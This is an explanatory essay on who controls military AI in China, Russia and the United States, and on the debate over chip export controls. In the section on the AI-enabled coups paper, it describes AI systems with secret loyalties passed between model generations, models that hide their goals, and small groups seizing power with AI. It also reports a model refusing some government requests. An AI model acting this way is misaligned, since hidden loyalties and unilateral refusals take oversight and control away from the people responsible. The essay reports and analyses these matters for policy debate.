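# Control of military AI in rival states: export controls, arms-control proposals and their record

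## What military AI decides, and what it means to control it

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once required a trained person, such as spotting a vehicle in a satellite image, assigning an aircraft to a target, or steering a drone through its last seconds of flight. China, Russia and the United States are all building it. In each country a small number of people can order its use and set the rules for it, and the other two governments have almost no say in those rules. A government that fears what a rival may do with such software has two broad options. It can withhold what the rival needs to build it, above all advanced computer chips, or it can negotiate limits that bind both sides. Each of the three is a rival to the other two, so Beijing and Moscow have worries similar to Washington's.

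### Weapons, command software and nuclear systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The main American rule, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines it in nearly the same words. States have never agreed on a definition, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the American one is based on the human operator's role, with little regard to the machine's sophistication. Quite old weapons can therefore qualify. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s, which arguably makes it autonomous in the Pentagon's sense, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

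Newer cases are harder to classify. Russia deployed a drone called the V2U in February 2025, and Just Security cites reports that it can find, choose and attack a target without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), ranks the V2U closest to true end-to-end autonomy but says nobody has fielded a system that fully achieves it. The two accounts differ mostly in how they define autonomy. CSIS means a drone that takes a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and works out how to strike it, which is much more than the Pentagon's definition requires.

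A command-support system, often called a decision-support system, sorts intelligence, proposes targets or drafts plans for a human commander, but does not fire weapons itself. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Israel has used two others, Lavender and Gospel, to find targets from satellite images, intercepted messages and drone footage. These systems can also help with logistics. One case study in *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is about getting ammunition to artillery units.

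Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures and machines that warns of an attack and carries nuclear orders. AI could be used at several points in it, for instance to classify early-warning satellite data or to draft options for a leader with minutes to choose. The best-known case of automation in nuclear command predates modern AI. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union brought into service a system called Perimeter, designed to allow retaliation even if a strike killed the country's leaders. Once the leadership had switched it on in a crisis, sensors monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected explosions and the links to the general staff were lost, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.

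### One strike, from sensor to weapon

Suppose in March 2026 an American targeting cell is hunting a mobile missile launcher in Iran. The launcher is invented, but the steps come from public accounts of Maven and American targeting practice.

Before any sensor detects the launcher, people have already decided that Iran is the enemy, that missile launchers matter, and under what rules of engagement a crew may fire. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) traces the campaign to an order from President Donald Trump. Commanders turn an order like that into objectives. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff puts those objectives first in the targeting cycle, before developing targets, working out which weapons could hit them, and the commander's decision. In a reservation to NATO's targeting manual (2016), the United States stated that its own joint targeting takes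 place "only against a named adversary in an approved plan or order".

Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Computer-vision models scan the images and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. They attach a confidence score to each detection, as Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* explains. Each detection is a guess, for example that an object is probably a launcher. A human analyst checks the label, but the check can fail when maps are out of date, as apparently happened before the strike on an Iranian school that the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* discusses.

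The cell must next establish whether the launcher is a lawful target and how urgent it is. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. Soldiers practised the whole process of finding and identifying possible targets, selecting the lawful ones, ranking them, assigning them to firing units and shooting. Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, now put intelligence reports into plain language and can search thousands of detections for a pattern over time, such as a launcher that returns to the same shed every night.

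Once the launcher is on the list, the software recommends aircraft or missiles within reach and ranks them. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer then reviews the options and either authorises the strike or sends it up the chain of command for further approval.

Software can then transmit the order. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports one such arrangement, which Palantir staff described to the defence publisher Janes. The software sends a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. The cell then watches the result on the same screens it used to find the target.

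At least three people have each approved a step in the process. The analyst approved a label, the officer approved a strike and the pilot approved the weapon's release. None of them chose the war or wrote the rules of engagement, and the pilot may not have seen any of the evidence.

The sequence also runs fast. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Maven's help, or about one every 86 seconds, although planners had probably picked many of them in advance. O'Connor puts the total after one month at 13,000. Probasco found that the 18th Airborne Corps, in its exercises, matched the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 for the earlier cell. Army leaders want to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, counting the targets they reject. Even when a person approves the targets, it is hard to know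 how much that person can really judge at such a pace.

### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists describe a person's place in this sequence in terms of a decision "loop." In the strike on the launcher, nothing fires until the officer approves, so the human is in the loop. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the Iran campaign this way on March 11, 2026, saying that humans always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

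If the software instead picks the launcher, assigns an uncrewed aircraft and sends the order itself, while the officer watches and can cancel, the human is on the loop. The human is out of the loop if the aircraft flies off with an instruction to destroy any launcher it finds in a certain valley and nobody supervises it.

The Pentagon uses its own terms for the same range. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which Just Security matches roughly to "in the loop". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which selects its own targets while a person stands ready to intervene, is closest to "on the loop". The distinction is blurry because an operator may also select a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation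 spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, the Pentagon's definitions do not settle whether it is still carrying out the brigade's selection or making its own.

The difference between these arrangements is often a setting. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. The drone can run a whole mission unaided, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Palantir's British defence lead, Polly Scully, told Rozouvan that the company's system can adapt, within the law, to however far a military "wants to automate targeting".

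American policy does not fix that setting either. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz 2025) points out that no rule requires a human in the loop, though Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often cite one. The Pentagon's directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from that review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming attack, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about any revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing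 or limit human judgment.

Command software fits this scheme badly. The directive covers only weapon systems, so on an ordinary reading much of what Maven does falls outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for a wider definition, under which software that selects targets and directs weapons against them without a human operator would itself count as an autonomous weapon. In the second version of the launcher strike, for example, the missile could be an ordinary one that hits whatever coordinates it receives. The software chose the target, and a rule about missiles would not cover that choice.

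### Whether a human controls, and which humans do

Human control means that a person can understand, approve, change or stop what a system does, but the term doesn't specify which person. Official standards don't specify this either. Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's includes "clear human responsibility", in wording collected by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site. Both a democracy and a dictatorship could meet either standard.

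The other question is who holds command authority, the legal or actual power to order the use of force and to set the rules that the systems follow. Control is concentrated when one person or a very small group holds this authority with few checks. Whether that is the case depends on who may give an order to use force, who can refuse it without being killed or dismissed, who learns that it was given, and who can remove the person who gave it.

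The two questions can have opposite answers. If a ruler approves every strike in person, understands the software and can halt any drone at will, human control is about as complete as it can be, yet no one else in the country can stop a strike. A parliament might instead debate and vote, in public, to station Harpy-like drones along a border. Many people would then share the authority, but nobody would approve each attack. Perimeter kept human beings in the loop to the end, while moving the power to start a nuclear war from the country's leaders to a few officers in a bunker.

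Automation may also affect the second question directly, because an order that needs 20 staff to carry out gives fewer people a chance to refuse than one that needs 2,000. This is an inference from the exercise figures, and the exercises did not test it. The 20 staff would also still depend on pilots, mechanics and munitions crews, who might refuse.

In early 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over whether a human must approve an attack, and over whether a private company or the government that buys from it gets to write that rule. Anthropic's Claude model supplied Maven's language abilities, but the company's terms barred fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which CSIS says obliges the Pentagon's vendors to remove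 Claude from products they use in Pentagon work.

### Export controls, arms control and the role of chips

An export control forbids anyone to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the system for goods with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, under thresholds it has revised several times. A government can impose such controls alone, without its rival's agreement and without promising anything in return, but the rival remains free to use what it already has, buy elsewhere or build its own.

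In an arms-control agreement, states agree to ban, cap or restrict a weapon or a way of using it. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and provided for inspections. Because each party gives something up, each wants proof that the other has done the same, and the process of getting that proof is called verification. Some agreements are binding treaties, while others are political pledges that no court can enforce. An agreement could require a government to keep a human in the loop. But governments are much less likely to let a foreign power specify which of their officials may order an attack, so negotiators tend to leave out the question of concentrated control.

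Chips became the point of control for AI largely because the other ingredients are harder to restrict. Researchers publish their methods, engineers change employers, and anyone with a copy of a trained model can make another for almost nothing. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can find. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the leading ones, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print their finest features. Mishra and colleagues count export controls on this hardware, along with the cost of talent and data, among the reasons smaller states cannot afford to build advanced models of their own. Chip controls are less effective against weapons that need little computing power, such as the Harpy, which Israel built more than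 thirty years ago without any of these chips.

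## Who commands military AI in China, Russia and the United States

The armed forces of China, Russia and the United States each answer to one person, but few of that person's orders are about software. The leader starts a war or approves a weapons programme, while ministries, headquarters and suppliers usually introduce AI at lower levels, through purchases and operating rules they work out among themselves. So the people who can order the use of force are often not the people who decide what AI systems may do. Outsiders can see much more of both groups in Washington than in Beijing or Moscow.

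### China

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, belongs to the Communist Party. Xi Jinping chairs its highest command, the Central Military Commission. The party and the state formally have separate commissions, but the same people sit on both. Since 1982 the state constitution has put the chairman in charge of all the commission's work, under what is called the "chairman responsibility system". The party added the same rule to its charter in 2017, as the PLA specialist Mulvenon recorded at the time.

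The commission's working rules are secret, but a Chinese journal article has described parts of them. Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* uses that article to show that the chairman must personally approve troop operations, senior appointments, and the development or import of major weapons. Xi must also sign every document issued in the commission's name. A vice-chairman needs his signature even to leave Beijing to inspect troops. A large autonomous-weapons programme would presumably need his approval, but a small software contract probably would not.

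Earlier party leaders had less control than Xi. From 1981 until he took over in 2012, someone other than the party's general secretary chaired the commission more than a third of the time. Vice-chairmen had considerable autonomy, and four powerful general departments stood between the chairman and the troops. Xi abolished those departments and made himself commander-in-chief of the joint operations centre, which gives him more direct control over the five regional theatre commands. The army, navy and other services now plan, train and equip their forces but are outside the operational chain of command, according to the Asia Society.

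Below Xi, authority looks more collective. The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'* describes a dual-command structure in which party committees lead at every level of the military and political commissars serve alongside commanders. Discipline inspectors also pass information directly to Xi, according to interviews cited by NDU Press (2019). These officials can cause problems for a general who strays from the party's orders, but none has any evident standing to stop Xi. Lim (2024), in *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?*, points out that Xi rebuilt the PLA's command structure but left the committees and commissars largely as they were. Lim concludes that Xi has strengthened his personal control at the expense of the party's institutional control.

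In January 2026 the authorities put Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department, under investigation. The PLA's newspaper accused both of "seriously trampling on and harming" the chairman responsibility system. Their fall left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had run the military's anti-corruption investigations, on a commission that had seven members in 2022. The party expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu on September 21, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

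ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) reports that the party's Central Committee then met in late October and filled none of the vacancies, but promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, where he is the only soldier. The commission has since issued new promotion rules that reward loyalty. RTP's *China revê critérios de promoção militar para reforçar lealdade política* reports that the commission still had two members when the rules came out. The next scheduled opportunity for a wide reshuffle is the party congress in the second half of 2027.

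Snape is cautious about whether the purge removed the last people who could argue with Xi. In her account, the chairman responsibility system had already weakened the commission, and the removals continued that trend. Xi probably lost advice, since Zhang Youxia had experience of conflict that few serving Chinese officers share, but there is no public sign that the other members could have overruled Xi before January.

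Xi's more practical problem may be getting people to carry out his orders. In a speech that the party published in October, he complained that officials applied some directives wrongly or ignored them. He was talking about a party of more than 100 million members, so the complaint may not apply to the PLA's combat units. The PLA's newspaper has also admitted that it is hard to judge officers' loyalty.

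Outsiders cannot be sure who holds some of China's most important military commands. In August 2026, acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Beijing had not announced the new theatre chiefs by the October plenum, but observers there worked out who they were likely to be from the insignia on generals' uniforms, according to UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China's plenum*.

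### What the PLA is trying to buy

Procurement notices reveal more about the software than official statements do. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found these in a larger collection using keyword searches and a language model, then read a large share of them themselves, focusing on command, intelligence and targeting.

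Many of the requests are for command-support systems. Some would gather news, social media and business data to forecast unrest or political tension abroad and at home. One would help operational commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events". The targeting requests mostly cover the early steps of a strike (finding, identifying and tracking a target), and a few cover damage assessment afterwards. Ships and submarines come up often. Another request is for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

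The PLA has long doubted its officers' ability to make decisions, and Probasco and colleagues think it sees command-support software as a way to compensate. The software could give a captain better information, so that he might need less supervision, or it could let a distant headquarters make his decisions for him. Control from headquarters would suit a leadership that worries about loyalty, but the requests contain too little detail to show which use the PLA intends.

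They are also poor evidence of what the PLA has. Most involve small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for prototypes, and none is for a major weapons system. The study could not establish which projects worked or which the PLA adopted. Readers can't easily check the quotations, because the documents have disappeared from the internet and the study doesn't cite them individually due to their sensitivity. China has also published no counterpart to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so a foreign government may learn that a PLA unit wanted target-recognition software but not who, if anyone, must approve its use in combat.

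### Russia

Under Russia's constitution, the president is supreme commander-in-chief, but the upper house of parliament must consent before he uses the armed forces abroad. It consented on February 22, 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, with no votes against. At a televised meeting of his Security Council on February 21, Vladimir Putin had members state one at a time whether they supported recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine. When the head of foreign intelligence hesitated, Putin told him to speak plainly.

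Russia's General Staff turns the president's decisions into plans and directs operations. The defence ministry handles equipment and set up a department for AI in 2022. In June 2025 Putin announced that Russia was forming a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems. But much of the drone development has come from frontline units, volunteers and private workshops. The autonomy of a drone like the V2U may therefore depend on the unit that flies it. Outsiders cannot establish whether any written Russian rule requires an operator to approve each attack, or whether units obey it.

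Refusing an order in Russia is dangerous. Parliament increased the penalties for desertion and disobedience in September 2022. In June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries mounted the one open armed challenge to the command, occupying a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and driving towards Moscow. They turned back within a day, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase that connects them to the nuclear command network. Public accounts differ on whether the president's permission is enough or whether one of the other two must confirm it. In either case, officers of the General Staff have to pass the order to the launch crews.

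Most public knowledge of Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death, comes from Soviet officers and designers who spoke after the Cold War. They said the leadership considered and rejected a fully automatic version, so the design kept duty officers in a bunker. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty, which is fairly good evidence that some form of it survived the Soviet Union. There is no comparable evidence about its present sensors, whether anyone has added machine learning, or what would happen if the officers in the bunker declined to launch, so descriptions of Perimeter as an AI doomsday machine go well beyond what anyone has shown.

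### The United States

American orders to use force run from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the head of a combatant command, such as Central Command. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises but commands no forces. As in China, the services mainly supply trained and equipped units.

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement, and the order is valid even if no advisers join the call. A Pentagon command centre confirms the president's identity with a code, then sends the order to the crews. The only legal check at this stage is officers' duty to refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the US nuclear forces, told a Senate hearing in 2017 that he would have refused to proceed with an unlawful order. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he didn't know exactly.

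Congress has more power over other uses of force, at least on paper. It alone can declare war. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities without its approval must report to it within 48 hours and generally stop using them after 60 days. Presidents have disputed parts of that law ever since. Because of a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress in practice needs a veto-proof majority to end a war against the president's wishes. It passed resolutions against American involvement in Yemen in 2019 and against hostilities with Iran in 2020, but Donald Trump vetoed both and the Senate failed to override him. Courts usually decline to decide whether a war is lawful.

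The Pentagon writes most of its own rules for military AI. Around the middle of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the department's main drone programmes under one manager who reports directly to the deputy secretary, Steven Feinberg. The deputy secretary can also waive the review of new autonomous weapons, so one office now oversees the effort to field these systems quickly and can exempt them from a check that might slow them down.

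On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that it will have "service-like authorities" and the job of spreading autonomous and robotic systems across the military. Trevithick's *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (2026) puts its start in late 2027. Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that each service will create its own component.

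Until then, an effort called Project Agincourt will move buying decisions and money closer to frontline units and will test systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat. Hegseth has described the new command as a supplier of autonomous systems. The 11 existing combatant commands would presumably still direct strikes, although he has left much of the new command's authority undefined.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

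A supplier can also try to restrict what an army does with its product. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, but the two sides later fell out over the company's limits on military use of Claude. Hegseth publicly called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon made the label official in early March 2026. Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive it (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

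Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. The law behind that designation covers adversaries who might sabotage or subvert government systems, and Lin held that the government had not justified treating Anthropic as one.

The other law is broader and covers "any person" who could disrupt or manipulate the technology, as *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative opinion site PJ Media, explains. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's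 good intentions but held that they made no legal difference, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

After that ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other federal agencies could still buy it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

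The majority's reasoning gives the Pentagon a possible reason to exclude any supplier that builds refusals into a model, even one that disclosed them from the start. The Pentagon's worry had some basis, because a commander needs to know whether a tool will work, and PJ Media reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some government requests about threat assessments and classified documents. Because Anthropic refused, the Pentagon lost a tool it was already using and had to defend its decision before judges, but it could still buy another company's model without the same limits.

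### Formal and working checks

All three countries have formal checks, meaning rules that give another person or body a say. China's legislature votes on the state commission's leadership, and party committees share authority with commanders. Russia's upper house votes on sending troops abroad. Neither legislature has publicly denied Xi or Putin a military decision. The limits that seem to work in China and Russia are informal, such as slow compliance, bad information or fear of a mutiny. A rival government cannot measure or rely on them.

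In the United States, Congress has failed to override a president's veto to end a war, and a company's contract terms did not bind the Pentagon for long. But Judge Lin ruled against the administration on military procurement, and Anthropic stayed in business and kept arguing its case in public. China and Russia have no known equivalent, and a supplier's private objection there might never become public.

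Even the checks that work in the United States are slow. The appeals court ruled more than six months after the Pentagon formalised its label, and the 60-day war-powers limit is far too long to affect the opening strikes of a campaign like the one in Iran. A nuclear order would leave only minutes, and in that time only the subordinates who have to pass it on or carry it out could stop an American or Russian president. China has not said publicly whether Xi could order a nuclear strike alone or would need the agreement of Zhang Shengmin, the only other member of the commission.

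## The case for denying chips to autocratic rulers, and the case for selling them

The main argument for keeping AI chips from autocratic governments is that AI could remove the last check on their rulers. A ruler whom no court or parliament can stop still needs people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The best-known opponent is Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, who thinks the United States gains more by selling to China than by refusing.

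### From many helpers to a few fingers on the button

Autocrats have always needed soldiers to shoot, police to make arrests and informers to report what people say. Amodei argues that this limits how repressive they can be, because many people will refuse to take part beyond some point, and Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the same argument. The argument is right up to a point, but the limit has been much looser for some rulers than for others. Stalin and Mao, for example, found enough helpers to cause millions of deaths.

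The next step in the argument is that AI could replace the helpers. Amodei means a system well beyond the software of early 2026. It would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and able to work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies at once. He thought it might be only a year or two away, but said it could take much longer. A government that had it could send armed drones to follow every citizen. It could read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with it, or give each person a chatbot that shaped their opinions over years. Amodei also imagines a "virtual Bismarck", an AI strategist that would plan how to use all of these together.

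His main fear about armies is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". One leader or a handful of people might run a drone force without anyone else's cooperation. The US Army's exercises with a much smaller targeting cell are a small step in that direction, but machines would also have to replace everyone else the cell relied on.

### How a small group could take power

A year before Amodei's essay, the research organisation Forethought examined the domestic side of this problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which considers the risk in any country, including established democracies. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, partly because they are loyal to their country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The paper describes three ways advanced AI could make that loyalty irrelevant.

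A leader could openly acquire AI systems that obey only that leader, which the report calls singular loyalty. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. Some would then obey an illegal order, even though nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

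A secret loyalty is harder to spot. The system appears to serve the army or the government but works for someone else, most likely the head of an AI company. That executive could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, and each generation could pass it on until an army bought one. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals until they get a chance to act on them. But in 2025 such deception was crude and easy to find, and Forethought believed that slipping it into a major model unnoticed would be very difficult.

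The remaining risk is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI that is far better at hacking, weapons design or strategy than anyone else's. They might hack the army's robots or secretly build their own. They might not need a large force, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

All this reasoning relies on scenarios and assumes AI much more capable than anything available when Forethought wrote. It also supports chip denial less than it first seems to. *AI-Enabled Coups* treats one AI project having a big lead as a danger in itself, and warns that a coup in the leading country, which it took to be the United States, could leave the plotters dominating the rest of the world. Export controls that hold China back might therefore make a seizure of power in Washington more dangerous for everyone else.

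### Why chips, and why now

Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools the "single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". According to Anthropic, China has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but cannot make enough advanced chips. Amodei estimated that China was several years behind the United States in mass-producing them, and expected the decisive period for AI to fall within those years. He expects China to make its own eventually, so he does not think denial can work for longer than that.

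A lead of a few years could become a lasting one if it compounds. A company with more chips can run more experiments, which helps it discover better training methods, and those let it do more with each chip. As AI takes over more of the research, the best models also help to build their successors. Amodei worries that whoever is ahead when this begins could become impossible to catch.

Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In the first, which it hopes for, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American ones (distillation), and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by putting AI into its economy and armed forces faster. Anthropic expects that a government with a new capability in targeting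 or drone swarms could field it within weeks. That looks too fast for the PLA, whose procurement requests allowed months just for what appear to be prototypes.

Amodei wants democracies to use part of their lead to be more cautious. In an essay on November 30, he asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also proposed that American companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. A company with a rival three months behind would find such a delay hard to accept.

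One objection is that nuclear weapons already protect the major powers from conquest. Amodei is not sure they will continue to. AI might find missile submarines or disable the satellites that warn of an attack, and a government might be unwilling to launch nuclear weapons at an enemy that had sent only drones. He also expects that defending against powerful AI will require similarly powerful AI. Nobody can test either claim yet, so they are reasons for caution more than evidence that deterrence will fail.

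Anthropic has a commercial interest in much of this because it competes with Chinese companies that offer cheaper models. In its May paper, it also asks Washington to punish distillation and promote exports of American AI, which would help it directly. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Anthropic listed its shares in mid-November in the largest initial public offering in history, so it now has shareholders who would benefit too. But Amodei is asking for tests and waiting periods that would slow his company down, and he says it has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The conflict of interest is a good reason to check Anthropic's estimates of China's weakness against other people's, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

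### Limits on democracies and AI companies

Amodei's list of possible abusers of AI starts with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, non-democratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies, which he admits are awkward for him to include. He worries about democracies because AI needs so few operators. Laws and customs stop a democratic government from turning its army or spies on its own people, but a small group with the right software might get around them.

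He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in any way that does not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would entirely rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He finds autonomous weapons a harder case because he thinks a country like Ukraine may need them. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes banning their domestic use, including by the police. When a military fields such weapons, a court or legal review panel might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. He also suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware, and that they accept outside governance. Anthropic's example of such governance is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

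Forethought's proposals target the people in charge more directly. It argues that no individual should be able to direct enough military AI to carry out a coup, and that armies should buy their systems from several suppliers. Governments should avoid merging AI development into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Companies should let auditors check their AI systems for secret loyalties, and their security should be strong enough to stop even their own senior executives. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections, but expects some, such as limits built into the technology, to be harder to undo.

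American practice is moving away from some of this advice. Forethought wants autonomous military systems that will sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists it is legal. A supplier that built in such refusals could lose its Pentagon contracts under the reasoning the appeals court accepted in Anthropic's case. Giving judges an off switch would also be a big change for American courts, which usually stay out of disputes over war.

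### A coalition that shares chips

The safeguards Amodei wants in the United States would not bind China or Russia. Internationally, he proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and withhold them from adversaries. Members would also agree on compatible safety rules, share the economic benefits of AI, and defend each other with AI-run drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States. The coalition would start with countries that already agree on these terms and admit others as they met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world.

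The United States needs partners because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through the Netherlands and Taiwan. The harder problem is making members keep their safeguards, since each country would retain full authority over its own affairs. It is unclear who would judge whether a member had dropped its safeguards, or what the others could then do. Punishing the United States would be especially difficult because American companies design most of the chips that make membership worth having.

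### The case for selling

Huang argues first that China already has the computing power that worries Amodei. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained it on a fairly ordinary amount of ordinary hardware, which China has plenty of. He said that Chinese chips are individually worse, but that China has enough spare electricity to use more of them. He also thinks that most progress in AI has come from better algorithms, and that a shortage of chips has pushed Chinese researchers to invent some very good ones.

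If China can get by without American chips, refusing to sell mostly helps Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Huang told Patel that the controls had "accelerated their chip industry". In a December 1 statement to Congress, quoted in Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*, he said the controls can give Huawei "a protected home market" in which to grow before it expands abroad. He compared this to 5G telephone networks, where he believes the United States gave up its lead. He fears that Chinese companies will release free models that run best on Chinese chips, and that developers in India, Africa and the Middle East will buy those chips to run them.

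On this view, selling also gives the United States leverage. Programmers who learn Nvidia's software tend to stay with it because rewriting their work for another chip is slow and expensive. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, described the aim as getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Members of the Trump administration have backed Huang's position, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The administration cleared Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its top model, for sale to China, but Nvidia has since stopped shipping it there.

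Huang told Congress that the United States should get the best chips first and in the greatest numbers, and that national security must set the limits on sales. His company, Nvidia, would profit from sales within those limits. He complained to investors in 2025 that a Chinese market worth $50 billion was "effectively closed" to American companies.

Patel doubted that buyers would stay locked in. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese companies still came to dominate electric cars and smartphones. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang answered that computing platforms are much harder to leave than car brands, as the long lives of Intel's and Arm's chip designs show. His argument holds for ordinary customers but is less convincing for a government that has made replacing foreign chips a national goal. If Washington ever used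 the leverage by cutting off supply, it would also give every buyer a reason to look elsewhere. Amodei rejects the addiction theory for a similar reason: he expects China to develop its own chip industry whatever the United States does, so he thinks sales would only help China in the meantime.

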